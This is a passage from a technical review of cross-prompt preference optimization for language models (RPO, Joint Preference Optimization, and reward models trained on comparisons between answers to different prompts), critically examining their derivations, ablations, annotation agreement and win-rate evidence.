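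A developer who knows that the answers to two related prompts should differ can write a same-prompt pair instead. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) does this for prompts with and without a negation. Its DPO baseline uses the model's answer to the original prompt as the rejected answer to the negated prompt, and an alternative as the approved answer. Because both answers follow the negated prompt, the pair directly marks repeating the original answer as the mistake.

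### Does similarity take care of the partition function?

The partition function Z(x) cancels only when both answers share a prompt, so for a constructed contrast the bracket in the score should also include the difference between the two prompts' values of β log Z(x). RPO leaves this difference out. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts have similar values of Z, and that dissimilar prompts get so little weight that the error hardly matters. (Their appendix prints Z(x) where log Z(x) belongs, but this slip doesn't affect training, because the code leaves Z out altogether.)

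The second half of the argument is weaker than it looks, because reducing the weight makes a mistaken comparison less influential but doesn't correct its direction. The weight multiplies the whole bracket, so it shrinks the error and the useful part of the score by the same factor. In the earlier example, the worse temperature conversion has a true reward 1 higher than the better parking letter, but an implicit reward 2 lower. RPO treats the letter as the winner because it was approved and the conversion was rejected. With a weight of 0.1, the two differences become 0.1 and 0.2, still with opposite signs.

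Training still raises the probability of an approved answer and lowers that of a rejected one, so the mistake doesn't teach the model to write bad conversions. But it changes how strongly training does each, and this can happen with similar prompts too. Suppose one prompt asks for 7 × 8 and another for 7,816 × 8,923. Let a right answer have a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with β = 0.1, and suppose the reference model gets the first right 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Then β log Z is 1.00 for the easy question and 0.54 for the hard one.

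The best possible policy would have an implicit-reward gap of only 0.54 between the right answer to the easy prompt and the wrong answer to the hard one, and 1.46 between the right answer to the hard prompt and the wrong answer to the easy one, although the true gap is 1 in both cases. With equal weights of 1, training would push about twice as hard on the first contrast, even though the reference model already had almost nothing to learn about 7 × 8. Z depends on how well the reference model answers a prompt, which is different from what the prompt is about, the property an embedding captures.

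Yin and colleagues list the constant Z as a limitation and suggest estimating it with a neural network. DRO does this with its learned baseline V(x).

### Results on dialogue and summaries

The main experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a set of 170,000 dialogues with two answers each. Each model first had SFT on the preferred answers. GPT-4 then compared its output with the preferred answers in the test data. With Mistral-7B, the win rates were:

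| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26% |
| RPO, uniform weights | 68.36% |
| RPO, diagonal weights (α = 0.8) | 69.92% |
| RPO, embedding weights, unpaired (τ = 0.75) | 75.00% |
| RPO, embedding weights, paired (τ = 0.5) | 78.52% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that contrasts between unrelated prompts hurt and contrasts between related prompts help. However, they calculated each win rate from only 256 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. Paired RPO won 201 of its comparisons, and DPO won 185 of its own. RPO's lead is 6.3 points when the models generate test answers by always choosing the most likely next word, but it falls to 1.8 and 2.7 points at two settings that allow some randomness.

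The full comparison covers three models and two other tests:

| Method | Llama-2-7B, dialogue | Llama-2-13B, dialogue | Mistral-7B, dialogue | Mistral-7B, summaries | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.90 | 48.05 | 48.24 | 28.52 | 13.68 |
| DPO | 63.67 | 63.28 | 72.26 | 48.83 | 30.84 |
| KTO | 67.78 | 71.48 | 61.13 | 39.45 | 15.06 |
| RPO, unpaired | 61.33 | 70.31 | 75.00 | 50.39 | 31.24 |
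| RPO, paired | 68.75 | 72.66 | 78.52 | 50.00 | 38.88 |

Paired RPO beats DPO in every column. The most convincing result is its 8-point lead on AlpacaEval 2, which is too large to be explained by the choice of the 805 prompts. The absolute scores are harder to interpret. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.6% on AlpacaEval 2 for a Mistral-7B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, less than half the 30.84% in the RPO paper. The training data differ, and perhaps the scoring does too, so only comparisons within the RPO paper are safe.

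Unpaired RPO's results are much less consistent. On Llama-2-7B it trails both DPO and KTO, and on Llama-2-13B it trails KTO by about a point. It clearly beats KTO only with Mistral-7B, where KTO was probably at a disadvantage because all the main runs used β = 0.1. When Yin and colleagues set β to 0.5, KTO's win rate with Mistral-7B rose from 61.13% to 65.23%. They call it surprising that unpaired RPO outperformed the paired version on summaries, but the difference between 50.39% and 50.00% is only one summary out of 256.

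The choice of embedding model made little difference. On Llama-2-7B, three embedding models at three temperatures all gave win rates between 65.23% and 68.75%, above DPO's 63.67%. Computing the similarity from the prompt and answer together, instead of the prompt alone, raised Mistral-7B's dialogue score to 80.86% but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score to 35.47%. Yin and colleagues kept the prompt-only version because it did better on the broader test.

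### A weight that also changes β

RPO's weights are inside the logistic function, so a weight of 0.5 has the same effect on a cell as halving β. Changing the weights therefore changes both the mix of comparisons and the strength of the tie to the reference model. The ablation was meant to test only the mix, so its results are hard to interpret.

In a batch of eight pairs whose prompts are all at distance 1 from one another, τ = 0.5 would give each judged pair a weight of 0.51 and each of the other seven cells in its row a weight of 0.07. A nominal β of 0.1 would then become an effective β of 0.051 on the judged pairs. DPO uses the full 0.1, and its win rate falls as β rises, from 72.26% at 0.1 to 64.85% at 0.5 and 58.59% at 0.8. DPO might also improve if β were lowered to 0.05, but Yin and colleagues did not test it below 0.1.

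Yin and colleagues found that RPO's win rate rose from 71.48% with a batch of two pairs per processor to 78.52% with eight, and attributed the increase to the larger matrix. But a larger batch also takes weight away from the judged pairs and so lowers their effective β, which raises the same question as before. The table orders these results by effective β, again assuming that the prompts in a batch are unrelated.

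| Method | Nominal β | Pairs per processor | Effective β on judged pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired RPO | 0.1 | 8 | 0.051 | 78.52% |
| Paired RPO | 0.1 | 6 | 0.060 | 74.61% |
| Paired RPO | 0.1 | 4 | 0.071 | 74.60% |
| Paired RPO | 0.1 | 2 | 0.088 | 71.48% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 8 | 0.100 | 72.26% |
| Paired RPO | 0.5 | 8 | 0.26 | 68.36% |
| Paired RPO | 0.8 | 8 | 0.41 | 63.67% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 8 | 0.50 | 64.85% |
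| DPO | 0.8 | 8 | 0.80 | 58.59% |

The win rates fall almost steadily down the table, with little sign of a separate benefit from the cross-prompt contrasts. This doesn't prove that a lower β explains RPO's lead, because the real distances between prompts are unknown, the margins of error are wide, and diagonal weighting doesn't fit the pattern, with an effective β of 0.08 and a win rate of only 69.92%. Running DPO at β = 0.05 would test the explanation and take little compute.

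For uniform weighting, the paper's text gives each cell a weight of 1/N, but the published code gives each cell a weight of 1 when it has no embeddings. With eight pairs, the effective β is 0.0125 under the text and 0.1 under the code. If the experiment used the code as printed, the poor result for uniform weights might come partly from the higher β. A random batch of eight unpaired examples probably contains few related prompts, so its embedding weights would also be nearly uniform, yet the unpaired version scored 75.00%.

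Putting the weights inside the logistic function can reverse their intended emphasis. In the batch of eight unrelated prompts, a judged pair starts with a gradient about seven times as large as that of an unrelated contrast. If every gap in log ratio grows to 60, the judged pair is close to the flat end of its logistic curve, while the unrelated contrasts, with a much lower effective β, are still near the steep middle. Each unrelated contrast then has a gradient about 20% larger than the judged pair's.

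### Moving the weight outside, in image models

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several of RPO's inventors, adapted the method to image generators in *Diffusion-RPO*. They moved the weight from inside log σ to in front of it because that worked better. In that position, the weight scales a contrast's influence without changing its β. They also computed similarity from the prompt and the image together, using CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space.

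They tested several temperatures with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. For general human preferences, 0.01 was the best setting overall and scored highest on two of five automatic measures. At that temperature, moving an image 0.1 further away cuts its weight by a factor of about 22,000. Nearly all the weight for each preferred image therefore falls on the nearest rejected image, which is probably the one made from the same prompt, so the best setting may have used very few cross-prompt contrasts.

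The result was different when the aim was to teach the model a single style. Gu and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of images, redrew one image from each pair in Van Gogh's style and labelled it as preferred. They then measured the distance between the model's images and the preferred ones (lower is better). The distance was 31.96 at a temperature of 0.01 and 13.25 at a temperature of 5, where the weights are almost uniform.

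These results suggest that constructed contrasts work well when the preference label depends on style and not on the prompt. The redrawn image of a castle is preferred to an ordinary photograph of a dog for the same reason that it is preferred to an ordinary photograph of the castle, so any preferred image makes a fair contrast with any rejected one. Whether an answer about photosynthesis is correct does depend on the prompt, and contrasting it with a bad parking letter provides much less information about its correctness. Properties such as politeness or a fixed output format are more like style in this respect.

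After SFT on the Van Gogh images, RPO with the same near-uniform weights gave a distance of 13.25, compared with 47.47 for an image version of DPO and 14.73 for a second round of SFT. Simply imitating the preferred images can therefore also produce most of RPO's advantage over DPO on this task. On general preferences with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SFT did better than both RPO and DPO. It scored 0.683 on ImageReward, one of the automatic measures, while RPO scored 0.342 and DPO 0.296.

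With the larger model SDXL, RPO used a temperature of 0.5 and scored 28.66 on HPSv2, a model trained to predict human preferences, compared with 28.08 for DPO. The two methods scored almost the same on ImageReward. Gu and colleagues reused DPO models from an earlier project, so small differences in score could come from other details of training.

### Few replications, and some relatives

Independent tests of RPO on language models are scarce, so the evidence for it comes mainly from its inventors, who have not published a comparison with DPO at a matching effective β. Jang and colleagues, for example, compared their own method with eleven earlier preference-tuning methods, including DPO and KTO, on four combinations of model and data, but did not include RPO.

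Few later methods contrast approved answers to one prompt with rejected answers to another, as RPO does. A related technique uses answers to other prompts in the batch as negative examples. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) includes these "batch negatives" among several kinds of artificial negatives, and trains with 11 negatives for each example. Nobody needs to have rejected the batch negatives, and they may be excellent answers to their own prompts.

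Other researchers change the input on purpose. *GAPO* (2025) contrasts prompts instead of answers. With 6,600 training examples, it scored 95.4% on one of its own tests, 12.5 points higher than the same algorithm trained on contrasts between answers. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models that answer questions about images. They add several "negative images" to each example, chosen to differ from the original in distinct ways, and report better results than earlier methods on five benchmarks.

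A developer who deliberately changes an input knows what differs between the two versions. If an answer describes a red car and the negative image shows a blue one, the model has to use the image to tell the two cases apart. In RPO, the difference between two prompts depends on which prompts are in the batch. But changing the input deliberately doesn't remove the problem with Z. Any DPO-style loss that compares the same answer under two inputs still contains the difference between their partition functions. Unlike a random pair of prompts, these inputs may differ in exactly the detail that makes one much harder for the reference model.

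## Joint Preference Optimization: asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts

RPO assumes that an approved answer to one prompt should beat a rejected answer to another, but a developer could instead ask people to compare the two. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues showed annotators two different prompts, each with one answer, and asked which answer was better. They also devised a training method for these judgements, which they first called DOVE and then renamed Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) in the version of the paper they published in 2025.

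The format needs only one answer per prompt, which helps in languages where text is scarce. It also allows many comparisons, since 11,800 prompts with one answer each give about 70 million possible pairs.

### What the annotators saw

The prompts came from two datasets that already had two answers to each prompt. One has 11,800 Reddit posts to summarise, and the other has 12,800 requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data, such as how to attract hummingbirds to a yard. For the cross-prompt comparisons, the team picked one of each prompt's two answers at random and matched it with an answer to another prompt from the same dataset.

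GPT-3.5 Turbo made about 50,000 judgements for $100, half on same-prompt pairs and half across prompts. The team gave it every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test judged another 2,000 comparisons for $720. Two workers judged each one, and they could also declare a tie.

According to the form, the workers' task was to decide whether response A answers instruction A better than response B answers instruction B. The suggested criteria were helpfulness, natural language and factual accuracy, but the form also had an instruction to follow their own preference. The final question was which "instruction, response pair" they preferred. That is a slightly different question, because someone can prefer a pair for its instruction.

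GPT-3.5 received looser instructions. It had to choose the better response, with accuracy, coherence and harmlessness listed as criteria. Only the accuracy criterion mentioned the instruction being answered.

Bansal and colleagues report how often the judges agreed:

| Data | Two people, same prompt | Two people, different prompts | GPT-3.5 and people, same prompt | GPT-3.5 and people, different prompts |
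|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| Dialogue | 70.1% | 68.8% | 72% | 71% |

The paper's text gives an average agreement of 68% between two people judging across prompts, but the table's figures average 65.4%. If the 2,000 human comparisons were spread evenly over the two datasets and two formats, the 7-point drop for summaries has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is probably real but may be small. Agreement on dialogue hardly changed, which is surprising because those prompts vary more in subject. One possible reason is that some dialogue answers are nonsensical and easy to spot whatever they're compared with, while comparing summaries of two posts means reading both posts.

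### Winners that lose to losers

A same-prompt comparison records which answer won but not whether it was good. Two winners from different prompts therefore look alike in the data, and so do two losers. When annotators compared such pairs, they preferred one answer to the other 71% of the time, averaged over both datasets and both kinds of judge. When they compared a winner from one prompt with a loser from another, they preferred the loser 19% of the time.

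| Data and judge | Two winners or two losers: judge chose one | Winner beat loser | Loser beat winner | Winner and loser tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-3.5 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 14.3% | 30.4% |
| Summaries, people | 73.8% | 41.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Dialogue, GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 54.5% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Dialogue, people | 77.9% | 57.1% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

The team also show an example of an answer that tied with the other answer to the same prompt and then lost to an answer to a different prompt, but they don't report how often this happens.

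They were surprised that the same-prompt winner failed to win 48% of the time (19% losses and 29% ties), and concluded that people's perception of an answer depends on what they compare it with. But the losses could occur even if every answer had a fixed quality, all prompts were equally hard and annotators never made mistakes. With two prompts and two answers to each, the winner from the first prompt loses to the loser from the second only if both of the first prompt's answers are worse than both of the second's. If all four answers come from the same distribution of quality, this happens in one case out of six, or 17%.

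Leaving out ties, the observed rate is 19/(19 + 52), or 27%. Labeling mistakes can account for the difference from the expected 17%. If 15% of the same-prompt labels were wrong at random, the expected rate would rise to 27%, and that error rate is plausible for annotators who agree about 70% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that each answer has a single fixed score. But they show that same-prompt labels are a poor guide to which of two answers to different prompts is better, and RPO relies on them for that comparison.

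### A loss on the prompt and the answer together

DPO's derivation chooses the best answers to each prompt separately. JPO instead treats the prompt and answer as one text that the model might write. Bansal and colleagues propose the loss by analogy with DPO, but it can also be derived from a similar objective. Let p(x, y) be the probability that the model writes prompt x followed by answer y, and maximise

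$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)\big).$$

The same algebra as before gives

$$p^*(x,y)=\frac1Z\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{x,y}p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This Z sums over prompts as well as answers, so it is a single number and no longer depends on x. Solving for the reward gives β log(p\*/p_ref) + β log Z, and the last term now cancels between any two prompt-answer pairs. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the JPO loss:

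$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{JPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w,y_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w,y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l,y_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\right)\right].$$

A language model can compute the joint probability as p(x) p(y | x), the probability of the prompt's text times the probability of the answer given the prompt. The expression inside σ then becomes

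$$\hat r(x_w,y_w)-\hat r(x_l,y_l)+\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)}\right].$$

If both answers share a prompt, the final bracket is zero and the loss reduces to the DPO loss. JPO can therefore train on same-prompt pairs and judged cross-prompt comparisons together.

### What the prompt term does

When the prompts differ, the bracket has a precise meaning. Adding up p\*(x, y) over all answers to x gives p\*(x) = p_ref(x) Z(x)/Z, where Z(x) is the partition function from DPO. For the best model, the extra term is therefore

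$$\beta\big[\log Z(x_w)-\log Z(x_l)\big],$$

which is exactly what RPO leaves out.

With β = 1, the implicit reward of the worse temperature conversion from earlier is 2 lower than that of the better parking letter. The prompt term adds 3.43 − 0.43 = 3, so the total difference is 1 and the predicted chance of preferring the conversion is 73%, the correct value. For the prompt term to reach 3, the model's odds of writing the temperature question rather than the parking request must become e³, or about 20, times the reference model's.

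This has no use in a product where users write the prompts. It also doesn't change the best answers, because dividing p\*(x, y) by p\*(x) gives back DPO's π\*(y | x). Any practical advantage over same-prompt pairs must therefore come from helping the model learn from limited data which answers are good.

The prompt term can also weaken training on the answers. It starts at zero, like the implicit rewards, and each update raises the probability of the winning prompt's text along with its answer. A Reddit post is much longer than its summary, so much of the update may go into the post. Suppose β = 0.1, the log-probability of the winner's post rises by 15, and that of the loser's post falls by 15. The expression inside σ grows by 3, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05 even if the model's summaries have not changed. The gradient on the summaries then shrinks to about a tenth of its initial size.

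It is unclear how much this happened in the experiments. DPO needs only the probability of the answer given the prompt, and Bansal and colleagues built on existing DPO code. They don't explain in their paper how they added the prompt's probability, and they didn't run an experiment without it to see what difference it makes.

### Gains in summaries and dialogue

The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each dataset with SFT, then trained it with DPO, KTO or JPO. GPT-3.5 supplied all the preference labels for this second stage. It also judged the results by comparing each model's answers to 500 new prompts with the answers people had preferred in the original data. The win rates are averages over three sampling temperatures and, for the preference methods, three training runs.

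| Training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO, same-prompt pairs | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO, same-prompt and cross-prompt | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| JPO, half of each, DPO's data size | 71.9% | not reported |
| JPO, cross-prompt only | 71.7% | 69% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, and led in all three runs on both datasets. But it trained on about twice as many comparisons. After ties were removed, DPO had 7,200 pairs for summaries, while JPO had those plus another 7,700 across prompts. In the half-and-half test on summaries, which is fairer, JPO still led by 4.2 points, so dataset size explains little of the gain there.

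KTO, which doesn't need cross-prompt judgements, came within 1.5 points of JPO on summaries, a gap well within the uncertainty for 500 prompts. Most of JPO's lead over DPO on that task may therefore reflect a weakness of DPO under these settings. The team chose the learning rate from three candidates and used the same settings for JPO and DPO, although the best rate may differ between them.

On dialogue, JPO's lead over KTO is larger (3.5 points), but cross-prompt comparisons alone did worse than DPO. The 69% figure appears in the 2024 version. The 2025 version reports this test only for summaries, where the result was favourable. The dialogue figures suggest that cross-prompt comparisons can usefully supplement same-prompt pairs but not replace them. However, there was no test at equal data size, so the extra labels could also explain the gain from combining the two.

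These gains are limited evidence of better answers because GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the results. Training on more of its labels should raise a model's win rate whether or not people would notice an improvement. Nobody trained a model on the human cross-prompt judgements, and the 2,000 human comparisons across both formats were probably too few for that. In a test with GPT-3.5's labels, JPO trained on 100 cross-prompt comparisons won 42.4% of the time on summaries, below SFT's 46.6% at the same temperature. The win rate reached 71.7% with 9,000 comparisons, less than a point higher than with 4,000.

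JPO also beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, but for that experiment the team paired approved and rejected answers from UltraFeedback without asking anyone to compare them. The result is therefore evidence about constructed pairs, as in RPO, and not about comparisons made by annotators.

### Easier prompt, nicer topic or better answer

Suppose an annotator prefers one prompt-answer pair to another. The choice could have at least three different causes, each calling for different training.

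An annotator may prefer an answer because its prompt was easier. Suppose the model converts 30 °C to 86 °F, as it almost always does, and also writes a parking letter that misses one legal argument. The annotator reasonably picks the conversion because nothing is wrong with it. But the letter is better than the model's usual letters, so training should make letters like it more likely.

Suppose one user asks for party games for a six-year-old and another asks for help with a condolence note. Both answers are sound and typical of the model, but the annotator picks the party prompt and its answer because the topic is more pleasant. Training should not make either answer more or less likely.

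Two users ask for summaries of two Reddit posts of similar length and difficulty. One summary covers the main event and the other leaves it out. The annotator picks the complete one because it is a better answer, so training should encourage it and discourage the other.

To quantify these cases, let a pair's score be the sum of three parts: how well the model usually answers the prompt, how appealing the topic is, and how much better or worse this answer is than the model's usual answer.

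| Reason for the choice | Winner's score | Loser's score | What training should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier prompt | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | Encourage the losing answer |
| More pleasant topic | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 | Leave both answers alone |
| Better answer | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | Encourage the winner, discourage the loser |

The winner leads by 2 in every row, so under Bradley-Terry an annotator would choose it 88% of the time. Each row would produce the same kind of record in the data file, and JPO would start by raising the probability of the winning answer and lowering that of the losing one.

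More cross-prompt comparisons can partly separate the causes. Combined with same-prompt pairs, they make it possible to estimate the difference between the two prompts' constants, which JPO's prompt term can absorb. But the typical standard and the topic's appeal are both part of the prompt-specific constant, so no number of comparisons can separate them. A developer who wants to find prompts the model handles badly, rather than ones annotators find dull, has to ask annotators a different question. In this study, each prompt appeared in only about two cross-prompt comparisons on average. That is too few to estimate even a single prompt's constant, so the model would have to infer it from similar prompts.

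### What the study reveals about the annotators' reasons

Bansal and colleagues did not separate these causes. Their form steers workers towards the quality of the answer, and the workers' explanations in all six published examples are about the answer. In one, a worker compared two answers that had both lost their same-prompt comparisons. The first suggested bathing an itchy dog in case its skin was dry, and the second refused to provide a chili recipe. The worker chose the first because it answered the question. Another worker preferred a rejected summary of a post about a fiancée's poor gifts to an accepted summary of a post about dating, because the rejected one gave a fuller picture of the writer's feelings.

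The workers' explanations are not always convincing. One answer listed uses for garlic, including soups, salads and stews. In the same-prompt comparison, a worker called it relevant. When the same answer lost to one about whether burning paper in a fireplace is safe, the stated reason was that it "didn't answer the query" and just gave a few facts, though it does answer its question. Perhaps the fireplace question seemed more serious, or two workers read the garlic answer differently. A worker's stated reason isn't enough to rule out an effect of the prompt.

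In comparisons across prompts, same-prompt winners beat same-prompt losers 73% of the time, excluding ties. If annotators had responded only to the prompts, winners and losers would have done equally well, so the answers clearly mattered. The prompts' difficulty or topic could still have had a smaller effect. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict the preferred pair from the two prompts alone, much as BCO predicts approval from a prompt. If it did much better than chance on new prompts, some of the preferences would reflect the prompts.

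The team recognise the problem in extreme cases, such as when one user asks how to cook fried rice and another asks how to steal a neighbour's wifi. A good answer to the second is a refusal, but an annotator may consistently prefer the helpful recipe. Training on that choice would make the refusal less likely, which is the opposite of what a developer wants. They suggest comparing answers only when the prompts are similar. That would reduce differences in difficulty and topic, but it would also leave no comparisons linking distant subjects.

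### Later discussion

Few studies seem to have followed up on human cross-prompt annotation. Sun and colleagues tested the format with a reward model in place of human annotators, so their work doesn't address what people mean by their choices.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which comparisons to label, argues that cross-prompt annotation is possible in practice if people judge by a single score that applies to every prompt and answer. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should then leave the answers comparable. But the score may change so abruptly between prompts that what a model learns from one doesn't carry over to another, as with the dog owner who asks about carrots and the one who asks about grapes. The paper cites RPO as empirical support for cross-prompt annotation, although nobody annotated RPO's cross-prompt contrasts.

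## Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons

Bansal and colleagues trained language models directly on comparisons between answers to different prompts. A developer can also use such comparisons to train a separate reward model. This avoids the partition function, because a reward model fits r directly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that the two answers in a comparison do not need to share a prompt. In their simulations, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than the same number of same-prompt ones.

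### Predicting a score from features

Rating N prompt-answer pairs separately from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Preference data usually has two answers per prompt and one comparison between them, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons. That is too few to give each answer its own rating, and a list of ratings would not cover new answers anyway.

Sports analysts have the same problem with a newly formed team, and they predict its strength from facts such as its line-up or its budget. Reward models work in a similar way. A language model turns the prompt and answer together into a vector of features Ψ(x, y), and the reward is a function of that vector. In the simplest case the function is a weighted sum, and the Bradley-Terry model becomes

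$$P\big((x_1,y_1)\succ(x_2,y_2)\big)=\sigma\big(w\cdot[\Psi(x_1,y_1)-\Psi(x_2,y_2)]\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, and it works whether or not x₁ and x₂ are the same. If they are the same, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as prompt length, has a difference of zero. Cross-prompt comparisons determine the weight of such a feature, but same-prompt pairs leave it undetermined, just as they do the prompt-specific constant.

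Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted this way recovers the true reward differences as the data grows. Their bound averages the error over the kind of pairs in the training data, so it doesn't cover differences between prompts if the network was trained on same-prompt pairs. The bound also shrinks slowly when there are many features. For the Gemma-2B embeddings in their experiments, which have 2,048 features, a thousand times more data would shrink it by only about 1%, under typical smoothness assumptions and ignoring logarithmic factors.

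### Order consistency

To choose the best of several answers, a developer needs to know how they rank, but not the probability that people prefer one to another. Sun and colleagues therefore propose *order consistency* as the goal. For any two prompt-answer pairs, the learned reward r̂ should put them in the same order as the true reward r:

$$\big[\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big]\,\big[r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big]>0.$$

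A reward model that satisfies this is a strictly increasing function of the true reward, perhaps with different spacing.

Knowing the true reward up to one increasing function shared by all prompts is more than a developer needs for choosing among answers to one prompt, since each prompt's answers would rank the same even if the function differed from prompt to prompt. It isn't enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because doubling every reward preserves the order but changes the best policy in the same way as halving β, the penalty's weight.

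If only the order of the rewards matters, an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model. Each comparison gives it two training records, the winner labeled 1 and the loser labeled 0, and it learns to predict the label from Ψ. Its log odds of a win serve as the reward. A classifier that gets both records right also ranks the pair correctly, so its chance of misranking a pair is at most the sum of its error rates on winners and losers.

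These log odds measure an answer's chance of beating a typical opponent, so they depend on which opponents it faced. The temperature conversions and parking letters from earlier show the effect:

| Answer | True reward | Log odds against the other answer to its prompt | Log odds against answers to the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better conversion | 4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Worse conversion | 2 | −2.0 | 1.7 |
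| Better letter | 1 | 2.0 | −1.7 |
| Worse letter | −1 | −2.0 | −3.6 |

With same-prompt opponents, the classifier learns only which answer to each prompt is better. With opponents from the other prompt, it also learns that conversions usually beat letters, but the gap between the two answers to each prompt narrows from 4.0 to 1.9. Conversions win 91% of the cross-prompt comparisons, so they make up 91% of the records labelled 1. This is the same prompt mismatch, but it occurs here without separately collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

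Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which matches more than 85% of noisy annotators' choices will usually agree with the true order. No model can predict random mistakes, so none can meet this threshold when annotators are wrong 15% of the time or more. In the main experiments, they were wrong 28% to 30% of the time.

### Cleaner labels, mostly about the prompt

The longer version of the paper adds a theoretical reason to compare answers across prompts. Sun and colleagues again assume that wider gaps in true reward mean fewer labelling mistakes, and gaps tend to be wider across prompts because some prompts are easier than others. The theorem concludes that labels are, on average, at least as accurate across prompts as within them. (It claims to cover any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of quality, but one step of the proof works only for normal distributions.)

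To see what the extra accuracy is about, split the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y)=b(x)+q(x,y).$$

The prompt part b(x) is the average reward of the model's answers to x. The answer part q(x, y) is how far the reward of answer y is above or below that average. In a same-prompt pair, b(x) cancels. Suppose b and q are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively.

| | Same prompt | Different prompts |
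|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reward gap | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 |
| Average size of the gap | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Correct labels under Bradley-Terry | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Share of the variance due to the prompts | 0% | 80% |

(Sun and colleagues give 67.5% for the same-prompt case, the figure quoted earlier. Their numbers leave out a factor of two, because the gap between two independent answers has twice the variance of a single answer.)

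The cross-prompt labels are cleaner, but they mostly reflect which prompt was easier. A reward model that scored only the prompt would match about 79% of them, compared with 84% for a perfect reward model, even though it could not distinguish between two answers to the same prompt. Accuracy on cross-prompt comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model selects answers.

The same theory also gives a reason to compare answers with similar rewards. If a reward model is slightly wrong about the probability p of a preference, its error in the reward gap is about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. That multiplier is 4 for evenly matched answers, 22 for a gap of 3 and 150 for a gap of 5. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. Labels are more likely to be right when the gap is wide, but they provide little information about its size.

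### Twelve thousand runs with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues used public reward models, which they called golden reward models, as annotators because hiring people for more than 12,000 training runs would have been far too expensive. To imitate human mistakes, they had the simulation pick the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(kΔ), where Δ is the gap between the golden scores and k is the annotator's sharpness. They varied k from 0.5 to 10, with a default of 1, which gave error rates between 38% and 5%.

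The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with about 42,000 training prompts in each. Six language models generated the answers: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, each before and after SFT on examples written by GPT-4. The reward models were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed Gemma-2B embeddings, so each took less than a minute to train on a 128-core machine. Most reward models for large language models are instead fine-tuned language models, whose features can change during training.

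To evaluate a reward model, the team generated 500 answers to each of about 2,300 test prompts and used the reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt. They then measured how much higher the golden reward model scored these picks than the base model's usual answers.

Classifiers generally chose better answers than Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human preference data is probably noisier than that, since even trained annotators often disagree. But Sun and colleagues used one default configuration throughout and acknowledge that tuning would probably improve the results, so the 10% threshold may not hold elsewhere.

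The team then compared same-prompt and cross-prompt annotation, using 40,000 comparisons for each. Cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models on both datasets, and again on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback when the helpfulness annotator supplied the labels.

To find out why, the team used the golden reward model to rank ten answers to each training prompt. When they kept only the two middle-ranked answers, reward models trained on same-prompt pairs often failed to improve on the base model, while cross-prompt comparisons worked much better. When they kept the best and worst answers instead, cross-prompt comparisons had a smaller advantage but did no obvious harm.

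Across all the settings, cross-prompt annotation helped more when the average gap between a prompt's two answers was smaller. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps about as small as the middle-ranked pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference data probably lacks variety in the same way.

### How comparing prompts can help choose between answers

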